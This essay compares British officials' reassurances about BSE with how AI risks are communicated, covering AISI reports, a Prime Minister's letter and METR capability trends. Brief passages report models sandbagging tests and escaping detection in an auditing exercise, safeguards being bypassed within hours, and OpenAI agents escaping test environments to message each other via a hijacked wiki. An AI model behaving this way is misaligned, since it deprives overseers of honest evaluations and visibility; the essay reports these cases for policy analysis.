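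Sir Kenneth Calman, who succeeded Acheson as Chief Medical Officer, later defended the word "safe". According to FWi's *Safe beef ‘did not mean zero risk’* (1998), he told the inquiry that he had meant negligible risk, not zero risk. He pointed out that when people call a driver safe, they do not mean that the driver will never have an accident.

That is a fair account of how people use the word "safe", but the comparison with driving is weak. Everyone knows that cars can kill, and most people have a rough idea how often it happens, so they can work out what "a safe driver" means. With BSE, nobody knew whether the danger existed. Calman also said that "safe" meant free from unacceptable risk. By that definition, somebody had already decided how much risk was acceptable without telling the public, so the public could not question the decision.

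Ministers also played down the offal ban. They presented it mainly as a convenient way to carry out the Southwood group's advice on baby food, since banning the offal altogether was simpler than writing special rules for one product. But the ban was the main protection for everyone who ate beef, and saying so would have meant telling people what it protected them from. Slaughterhouse workers and meat inspectors heard the same baby food explanation as the public, which gave them little reason to be thorough about an awkward and unpleasant job. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's history of BSE is subtitled "how reassurances undermined precaution", and the offal ban is probably the clearest example.

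The gap between private advice and public statements was widest in the spring of 1990. SEAC advised in May that it would not be justified to say categorically that there was no risk to people. On 15 May a minister at MAFF told Parliament in a written answer that British beef was "perfectly safe to eat" and that schools could serve it "with complete confidence". He attributed this view to "our top scientists" and to European experts (Hansard, 1990).

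He may have written that before SEAC gave its advice, but Gummer's answer on 28 June came after it. An MP asked whether the current scientific advice still showed that beef was safe to eat, and Hansard gives his reply as "Yes."

Gummer could defend that answer, because SEAC did think people could go on eating beef. But the scientists had also told the government that nobody could rule out a risk, and Gummer left that out.

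The BSE Inquiry found the same problem throughout the period. The government did not hide the discoveries that cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie, but it never told the public that infection now seemed more likely. Anyone who read a newspaper could learn about the cat, but they had to work out for themselves what it meant while ministers kept repeating the old conclusion.

### "Leaning into the wind"

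Officials knew they were erring on the side of reassurance. One defended this to the inquiry as "leaning into the wind". He meant that if the press exaggerated a danger, a balanced official statement would still leave people too frightened, so officials had to lean towards reassurance.

There is some logic in this. Suppose that scientists put a risk at 10 per cent and newspapers put it at 18 per cent, and that people believe the average of what newspapers and officials tell them. If officials honestly say 10 per cent, people will believe 14 per cent. If officials say 2 per cent, people will believe 10 per cent, which matches the scientists' estimate.

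But this works only until people suspect that officials are shading their figures. After that, they will discount even accurate ones. Officials also have to stop understating the risk when the evidence changes. If new research raises the scientists' estimate to 25 per cent, the newspapers' 18 per cent is too low. Officials who go on saying 2 per cent will keep public belief at 10 per cent, less than half the new estimate.

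The inquiry recommended openness instead. It argued that a government can earn trust only by being open, which includes admitting uncertainty, and that officials should trust the public to respond rationally. The new Food Standards Agency adopted this view at once. In a statement reported by Just Food, its chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so".

Ministers in 1990 expected the opposite reaction, and some of their supporters were impatient with anyone who raised doubts. On 17 May a Conservative MP, Paul Marland, told the Commons that the opposition preferred "to be guided by a bogus professor and a dead cat". Gummer replied more gently, according to Hansard, that people were bound to be anxious, but he too told those who tried to exploit that anxiety to examine their motives.

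British experience gives the inquiry's view mixed support. In December 1997 SEAC estimated about a 5 per cent chance that beef on the bone would give one person vCJD in the following year. The government published the advice and banned the sale of beef on the bone. Some shoppers hurried to buy ribs and T-bone steaks before the ban took effect, which may have been unwise but was not panic about the risk. This was a fairly easy test of openness, though, because the estimated risk was tiny and the most worried people had probably stopped eating beef already.

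A warning about contraceptive pills two years earlier had gone much worse. In October 1995 the government's Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that some newer pills carried about twice the risk of blood clots that older ones did. This was true, but the difference was between about one woman in 7,000 and two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy causes blood clots more often than these pills did. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate that an extra 13,000 abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

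This case does not show that the public is irrational, though officials who feared a scare could point to it. Stopping a medicine is sensible if all you know is that it doubles a serious risk. The committee had been open about the danger but had left out the figure people needed to judge it.

### Experiments on uncertainty and trust

Researchers have since tested whether people trust a source less when it admits doubt. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact about a subject such as immigration or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others read a statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number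 and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Kerr and colleagues found a similar difference between ranges and vague caveats in their larger study of Covid-19 figures.

These results are encouraging for a body such as AISI when it publishes test scores. They apply less well to BSE in 1990. A range around a migration figure conveys uncertainty only about the amount of migration, but officials would have had to tell people that they did not know whether beef could kill them.

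Openness can also mean revealing that experts disagree, which seems more likely to reduce trust. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments and found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while ranges and margins of error usually had no effect or a positive one. A committee that publishes a dissenting opinion should therefore expect to lose some trust at first, even if it is right to publish.

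Most of these experiments measured trust right after people read the statement, but the government's reassurances about BSE did the most damage years later, when it had to withdraw them.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce that situation in *The Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic*. They randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement that either expressed certainty or admitted uncertainty about how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked. Both groups then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell further among people who had read the certain version.

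Both differences were 0.34 standard deviations, or about a third of the normal spread between people. With one person picked at random from each group, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that the one who had read the version that expressed certainty had lost more trust. The 95 per cent intervals ran from 0.12 to 0.56, so the true effect could be quite small or fairly large.

*Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on Covid-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down uncertainty could increase support for policies based on the science, but the gain could shrink or turn into a loss of trust when the projections later changed. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some of the experiments, which is harder to reconcile with van der Bles and colleagues' results. Covid-19 projections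 concerned the future and were politically contested in America, and both may make a caveat sound more like an admission of failure.

Putting these findings together suggests that honesty is not always the best way to maximise trust. Suppose that admitting doubt costs 0.1 units of trust immediately, on the same scale as Batteux and colleagues' result, and that it saves 0.34 units if events later contradict the statement. An official who cares only about trust should then admit doubt if the chance of contradiction is above

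0.1 / 0.34 = 0.29, or 29 per cent.

The figure of 0.1 is invented, but any immediate loss of trust produces a similar threshold. On these numbers, an official who thought in 1989 that BSE had a 5 per cent chance of infecting people would have protected trust better by sounding certain.

The loss of trust measured in the experiment is far too small for BSE, however. Participants read that a vaccine might work less well than the government had said, whereas the British public learned in 1996 that people were dying. If such a broken reassurance lowers trust by 2 units, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the best reason for openness, that people use the information. A parent who knew of the doubt in 1990 could have stopped buying cheap burgers, whether or not the warning made them trust MAFF.

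### Reassuring statements about AI

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains a more careful version of "no evidence". AISI reported that success rates on its tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. It also found that some models could sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test, when told to. But it wrote that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting either spontaneously.

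The word "yet" is an improvement on the BSE statements, and so is putting the rising test scores next to it. But the sentence covers both self-copying and sandbagging, and a lack of evidence is much less reassuring about sandbagging. A model that tried to copy itself would probably leave traces that testers could find, while one that sandbagged well would look like a weaker model.

AISI had good reason to know this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) described an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them but could not do it reliably. If AISI had added "and we might not notice if they did" to its statement on sandbagging, readers would have known not to take much comfort from it.

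The publicity for the Trends Report shows how emphasis can change as a finding reaches the public. AISI wrote that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. On the technology site Digit, Greenberg wrote that while "every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", protection varied between companies and "huge strides are being made". This is accurate, but it puts the bad news in a subordinate clause. The main evidence of progress was that testers needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safeguards, compared with minutes for an earlier model. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, but a determined attacker can easily spare several hours.

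In the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that responsible development meant "making sure protections are robust". He was describing an aim, but anyone who read only that quotation might think the government had achieved it. Peter Kyle had been franker earlier in 2025, when he was technology secretary. He wrote to Parliament about the possibility that AI models might themselves become a source of danger and admitted that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks", which MAFF could also have said about beef.

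Officials also need to understand a finding well enough to describe its limits. In an August 2026 letter to the AI minister, the Royal Statistical Society listed interpreting and communicating uncertainty among the skills regulators would need to evaluate AI. The society worried that Britain's rules for AI had developed faster than the country's ability to test the systems.

#### No immediate threat

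On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models at the time. They did not say which algorithms were affected or how the methods worked. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

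Unlike SEAC's sentence about offal, much of the missing detail could help someone do harm, so there is a strong case for withholding it. The discovery had also been examined outside the companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had learned of the discovery from the American government, had confirmed that it was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat.

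Even so, "no immediate threat" has some of the same weaknesses as "beef is safe". It is presumably true only until someone hostile finds the same methods, and the statement's readers cannot judge how long that will take. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month that nobody could assume such discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and decipher them once a method becomes available. A weakness that becomes usable in five years therefore already matters to a hospital whose records must stay private for decades, though it may hardly matter to a shop taking card payments.

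The companies' actions were more cautious than their words. Both brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs. Similarly, in the BSE case, pet food makers decided to stop using cattle offal while people were still eating it. The companies may just be prudent, but other organisations would want to know whether they should do the same.

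The companies could have given that advice without helping an attacker. For example, they could have said, "We see no immediate threat unless someone else finds these methods, and we cannot predict when that will happen. If your data must stay secret for more than a few years, start moving to the new standards now."

### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's speech

In November 2026 Andy Burnham made AISI's warning his main message, although the BSE pattern suggests that a minister would remove his scientists' warnings. In a four-page letter, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told him that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. As a result, they wrote, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

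They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted both passages and reported that Burnham read out the letter's conclusion, including its main caveat, to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He told them that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

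Other accounts did not always keep the caveat. In the press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), officials kept some doubt in their summary of his evidence but quoted a statement from him that contained none. ABC News' headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), went further.

| Where the warning appeared | Wording | Doubt that remains |
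|---|---|---|
| AISI's conclusion, as Burnham read it to MPs | "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster" than control of it | Strong and explicit |
| Summary in the press release | "it looks like we could be approaching a moment" when AI needs little or no human help | Some |
| Burnham's quotation in the press release | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | None about the direction or the danger |
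| ABC News headline | The world "is at" a tipping point | None, and the moment has arrived |

Burnham's quotation is partly fair to the letter. "Approaching" is a reasonable paraphrase of "come a lot closer". But the tipping point is "dangerous" because AI might outrun people's ability to control it, and AISI was highly uncertain about whether that would happen.

Other journalists were more careful. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) kept the "could" in its headline, and Self (2026), in *Burnham*, described AI as "nearing" a tipping point. PoliticsHome published its first version at 2.58 pm, but the government did not put the letter online until 3.24 pm. For the first half hour, reporters quoting the Prime Minister could not check what he said against his advisers. Publishing the letter an hour before the hearing would have solved this.

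Publishing the letter was still a great improvement on 1990. Burnham asked AISI to make it public, so anyone can see that his press release omitted the letter's words "highly uncertain". In 1990, readers of Gummer's one-word answer had no SEAC advice to compare it with.

The letter's phrase "highly uncertain" is itself too vague, because it could describe an estimate of 5 per cent or one of 60 per cent. An adviser who wanted the Prime Minister to act in proportion to the risk would have given a range. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This statement is alarming rather than reassuring, but it has a similar gap to "no evidence that BSE infects people". Nobody has built those systems, so tests on them could not yet have produced evidence, however good the techniques might be.

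The two statements are not equally misleading, though. Someone who wants to rely on a safeguard needs evidence that it works, so without it they have good reason to hold back. With BSE, officials used a lack of evidence as a reason to carry on.

Burnham had less certain evidence about a cyberattack that had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The Straits Times reported him as saying there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The Prime Minister's Office said that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. That is some evidence, but skilled people can also work fast. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If investigators identify such attacks by their speed and nature, some of the increase could be because they are looking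 harder.

### Overstated risk

An official body can also mislead people by exaggerating a danger. Unlike the beef trade, AI companies may benefit from alarm, and the sums involved are now very large.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connected talk of an "intelligence explosion" with the financial boom in AI. Salvaggio wrote it just before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a valuation the company hoped would reach $1.4 trillion. Earlier that month, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted an addition to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Mowshowitz called this sentence highly scary, but an investor could read it as a promise that Anthropic was about to pull ahead of its rivals.

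This gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate, but a prospectus is a risky place to do it, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Companies also use prospectuses to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from such lawsuits. The warning is therefore probably not made up outright, but by saying "may" the company commits itself to very little.

Some people who have quit their jobs repeat the warnings. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people who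 work together can share a mistaken belief, and MAFF's officials were sincere as well.

Exaggeration can also come from word choice. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) argued that calling AI agents “rogue” when they break out of their test environments made good headlines but hid more important matters. One of his examples was a group of OpenAI agents that took over an old German wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI had apparently known about this for months without disclosing it. A reader who pictures a rebellious machine may not ask why the company kept quiet. Moody did not dismiss the danger, and his article also covered researchers' calls to slow AI development.

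*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and false information. This is good evidence against one version of an objection that critics of AI warnings often raise, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The experiments covered only immediate reactions to headlines. They did not test how people respond when an official body admits that it is unsure about AI, or when a warning turns out to be wrong.

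A false alarm may make people less willing to believe the next warning. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since. But a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been reasonable. OpenAI could have better protected its credibility by saying at the start how likely it thought misuse was and what would change its mind.

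AISI also has conflicting interests. It could lose access if it reports bluntly on one company's safeguards, whereas a general warning about future AI annoys no particular developer and makes the institute look more necessary. Just before the letter, the government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. The letter therefore cannot have secured that money, but advisers who warn of growing danger can reasonably expect more funding.

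Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on AISI's letter. The Prime Minister's Office attributed his warning to his conversations with both AISI and the companies. AISI's agreement with the companies is valuable confirmation if AISI reached its view from its own tests, but not if it relied mainly on what they told it about their research, because the Prime Minister was then hearing the same evidence twice.

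AISI can measure for itself how well a model writes code or breaks into a network. It is much less able to measure how much AI is speeding up work inside the companies, which is central to the claim about self-improvement, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence on that subject. AISI could reduce much of the suspicion by marking which parts of such a letter come from its own tests, which from companies, and which from its staff's judgement.

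## Updating the advice and acting on it

Ministers and officials kept citing the Southwood report until the mid-1990s, long after its main argument had weakened. By then the government had a newer committee and newer evidence, but nobody told the public that the old judgement no longer held.

### A judgement nobody withdrew

The cat with BSE in May 1990 was the first serious evidence against the Southwood group's comparison with scrapie. Later that year government scientists gave a pig BSE by injecting it with infected brain tissue, and in 1993 researchers reported doing the same to small monkeys called marmosets. Injection is a much harsher test than eating, and scrapie infected the marmosets too, so neither experiment showed that beef was dangerous. But each left less reason to assume that people were protected.

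The BSE Inquiry found that people came to cite the Southwood report as if it had settled the matter, although it gave only a provisional opinion. As late as December 1995, the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from what was then in the food chain.

Part of the explanation may be administrative. The Southwood group disbanded after it reported, so it could not issue a correction. SEAC took over the subject, but nobody was assigned to withdraw the 1989 conclusion. An official drafting a minister's answer could copy the reference from the previous answer.

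### "Remote" in 1994

SEAC also called the risk remote in 1994, but only because precautions were in place. It was relying on the offal ban, which did not exist when the Southwood group made its judgement. New evidence was still exposing gaps in the ban. That year an experiment found infectivity in the intestines of calves that had eaten infected brain, and ministers extended the ban to some of the calf tissues they had exempted in 1989.

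Some invented figures show how the word could stay the same while the danger changed. Suppose that in 1989 advisers saw a 5 per cent chance that BSE could infect people, and that all the dangerous tissue was reaching food. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of the risk:

0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

By 1994 they see a 50 per cent chance that BSE can infect people, but they believe the ban keeps out 90 per cent of the tissue:

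0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The overall risk is the same, so "remote" is as accurate as before. But if slaughterhouses actually keep out only 60 per cent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is four times as high. On the 1989 estimate, the same lapse would have added only a tenth as much risk.

The inquiry found that SEAC's 1994 paper did not make clear that the assessment had worsened, and that the public never heard that it had. SEAC has a partial defence. The overall risk may not have risen, and officials had assured its members that the ban was working. But the committee could have explained the change in a few sentences:

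> We still think the risk to people is remote, but for a different reason. The Southwood group thought BSE was unlikely to infect people. We are less sure of that, and we now rely on slaughterhouses to keep the most dangerous tissues out of food. If they fail, our judgement no longer holds.

A journalist or meat inspector who read this in 1994 would have known which rule to check, a year before government vets found spinal cord in carcasses.

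### No plan for a human case

In October 1995 The Lancet published reports of two British teenagers with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which usually strikes people in their sixties. The reports made it sensible to prepare for the possibility that BSE could infect people, though they did not prove a link. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government had no contingency plan when scientists concluded five months later that BSE had probably infected people.

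SEAC therefore had to recommend new precautions in a hurry. It advised that licensed plants should debone carcasses from cattle over 30 months old, since older animals were more likely to be in the late, most infectious stages of the disease. Ministers announced this on 20 March 1996 along with the news of the human cases. The scheme was unworkable. Farmers' leaders and retailers told the government that customers would not trust meat from older cattle however carefully the plants deboned it, and eight days later ministers banned its sale.

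The government then had to destroy the older cattle, which overwhelmed the plants that could do it. Contractors put carcasses in cold storage, and many farmers waited months to get rid of their animals. A few officials could have foreseen much of this in 1995 by asking supermarkets what they would still sell and renderers how many carcasses they could handle. They would at least have known that deboning needed the retailers' support, even though they could not have predicted exactly how shoppers would react.

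Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2007), in *Mad Cow Disease*, argue that the government's early responses limited what it could do later. It had committed itself to certainty and an assumption of zero risk, and then struggled to defend that position as contrary evidence accumulated. A contingency plan would have been awkward because a leak would have shown that officials were preparing for something ministers had called inconceivable.

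The phrase "painted into a corner" in their subtitle is slightly too strong, because ministers could still add precautions, as they did when they tightened the rules on cattle tissues in 1994 and 1995. But they found it much harder to say why a precaution was necessary, or to prepare openly for being wrong.

### Did reassurance make beef less safe?

The BSE Inquiry concluded that the reassurances had also weakened the precautions, because slaughterhouse staff and the officials responsible for the rules did not believe the danger was real and took less care. If that is right, the reassurances helped make beef more dangerous.

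The evidence for this is mixed. Some of it comes from minutes that officials wrote at the time and not to impress an inquiry. But the minutes about head meat and mechanically recovered meat show a wish to avoid awkward questions at least as clearly as they show disbelief. Later statements from people in the meat trade are less reliable. "Nobody told us it was dangerous" may be true, but it also gives them an excuse for having left spinal cord in a carcass.

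Slaughterhouses had other reasons to cut corners, since removing the cord was slow and local inspection was uneven. Feed mills also let meat and bonemeal contaminate cattle feed for years after the feed ban, although everyone in the trade knew that cattle could catch BSE from it. Doubt about whether the hazard existed cannot explain that failure. The mills may still have thought that traces were harmless, because researchers did not show until the mid-1990s that a single gram of infected brain could infect a calf.

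Experiments on health behaviour suggest that people's beliefs about a risk somewhat affect how they act. In 2014 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran and his colleagues combined studies in which researchers had made people see a risk as greater. On average, behaviour changed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. But most of those people were protecting themselves, while a slaughterhouse worker was mainly protecting strangers.

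Any improvement in slaughterhouse compliance after 20 March 1996 could have come from everybody learning of the danger that day, or from the tighter rules and enforcement that the government introduced at about the same time. Disbelief in the danger probably made poor compliance worse but wasn't its main cause. Telling staff the real reason for a rule is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, while unannounced inspections work whatever the staff believe.

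### A tenfold change in a year

Advice about AI can go out of date much faster. In June 2026 the heads of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

METR measures this change with a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that multiplies them by

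2^(12/3.6) = 10.

AI models' time horizons on hacking and programming tasks grow by a factor of about 1.8 over three months and about 3.2 over six. An annual report on either skill could therefore describe models with a tenth of the time horizon of those in use when the next report appears.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If a doubling time of 3.6 months were wrong by 10 per cent, horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 a year. But a consistent error in the human times could make METR's horizon estimates too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

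A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are now well past 30 minutes.

The hardest objection to answer is that test scores may not reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. It also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A tenfold rise in the time horizon is therefore a good reason to review advice, but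 it does not show that the danger has risen tenfold.

Epoch AI found that AI progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers can train models on them. Progress may be slower in other fields, so advice about hacking may need updating sooner than advice about, say, persuasion.

The pace of AI progress can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). If progress doubles in speed, the change an institute expected over a year takes six months, so a review date based on the old rate comes too late.

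Governments can use these rates to decide when to start preparing. Suppose that officials think models with a time horizon of 100 hours would require a precaution that takes six months to set up. If horizons grow 3.2-fold in that time, work must start when the best models reach

100 / 3.2 = 31 hours.

If the true horizon might be 2.3 times the measured one, a cautious government would start acting when the measured horizon reaches about 14 hours. The 100-hour limit is invented, and a real plan would need direct tests of the dangerous ability. But the same reasoning shows why SEAC should not have had to design a deboning scheme after the first human cases appeared.

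### How AI bodies revise their advice

A forecast's end date is a poor guide to how long its advice will last. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published AI assessments in 2024 and 2025 that each looked ahead about two years, and it issued a new one before either period had ended. Its autumn 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028.

| Body | Regular schedule | Between editions |
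|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A full edition about once a year | Two shorter "key updates" in autumn 2025 |
| UN scientific panel | A summary report each year | Up to two updates a year to the General Assembly |
| AISI | *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025 | Results of individual studies |
| CAISI | Follows the release of models it chooses to assess | A separate assessment for each model |
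| NCSC | An annual review | Forward-looking assessments and blog posts |
| Developers that signed the EU code | At least every six months for their most capable models | Sooner if events undermine their reasons for accepting a risk |

The EU code comes closest to dealing with the problem in SEAC's 1994 paper, because it ties revision to the reasons behind a judgement. A developer should update its report if, for example, new tools make a model much more capable or a serious incident casts doubt on its safeguards. The weakness is that the developer usually has to notice and admit that this has happened. California's law adds a useful requirement that a large developer that materially changes its published safety plan must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

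Testers also need to retest models after release. Users can give an old model better tools or more computing power, so its abilities can grow even if the developer never changes it. Testers who schedule tests only around new releases would miss these gains.

#### Changing a judgement in public

The AI Security Institute has openly revised one of its estimates for the worse. When it reported that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones at hacking, it gave the old and new figures in the same sentence, so readers could see how much the gap had narrowed.

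However, this revision was a fairly easy test of AISI's independence. The unwelcome news was about models that anyone can download, so the developers of closed models, whose cooperation AISI depends on, had little reason to object. AISI would find it harder to announce that it had lost confidence in safeguards it had praised at one of those companies.

The NCSC's language also became more urgent in 2026. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency judged that AI was highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. In December, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The two statements are compatible, since attackers can become more dangerous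 without changing their goals. But a security manager who had planned around the first would need to know which of its judgements still held.

One of the clearest revisions came from an individual, Ajeya Cotra. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. She set out her old forecast, the new evidence and its margin of error, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

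That margin is a reason not to revise too eagerly. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast. But they used newer and harder tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that it had needed new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. An update should therefore make clear whether the models changed, the tests changed, or both.

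The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has lowered and later raised a key estimate, the amount the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of its likely range from 2°C to 1.5°C, stating the previous figure and explaining the change. In 2021 it raised the bottom of the range to 2.5°C. Critics of climate policy used the first revision, but the panel would have been in a much weaker position if others had discovered an unexplained change.

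### A model update notice

AISI's revised estimate contains most of what a good update notice needs. A fuller version might read:

> Through most of 2025, we judged that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. After testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, we now put the gap at 4 to 7 months, and we are more concerned than we were. We used the same tasks as before, so a change in our tests does not explain the difference. Fixing software quickly now matters more. When a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking ability, we advise planning on the assumption that attackers could have a similar model without safeguards within four months, and the closed developer's filters cannot protect you from that model. We will review this judgement by 1 April 2027, or within two weeks if a new open model narrows the gap to less than three months. We advise keeping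 these precautions in place until we publish a replacement, even if the review is late.

The two estimates and the model names are AISI's. The rest is invented, including the claim about using the same tasks, which AISI would have to check. SEAC's 1994 paper most needed the plain statement "we are more concerned than we were", because readers should not have to compare two documents to learn whether the danger has grown.

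The last sentence of the notice deals with a risk of expiry dates. If advice lapses without comment, a busy official may assume the danger has passed. A company that dislikes a warning would then benefit from any delay in renewing it.

Frequent reviews take staff away from testing, and each one gives companies another chance to ask for softer wording. Readers may stop paying attention if the advice changes with every model. An institute can limit these problems by stating in advance what would make it change its advice, and by publishing one dated line when nothing has changed. If SEAC had been required to confirm the Southwood judgement in writing each year, its members would have had to consider in 1990 whether the discovery of a spongiform encephalopathy in a cat changed it.

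The notice also has to reach people who are still using the old version. The consultancy Booz Allen handled this well when it revised its ranking of AI models' hacking abilities in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It left the original text unchanged but stated on the first page that an addendum replaces some of the rankings. The government could have attached a similar page to the Southwood report in 1990 and sent it to the officials who drafted ministers' answers.
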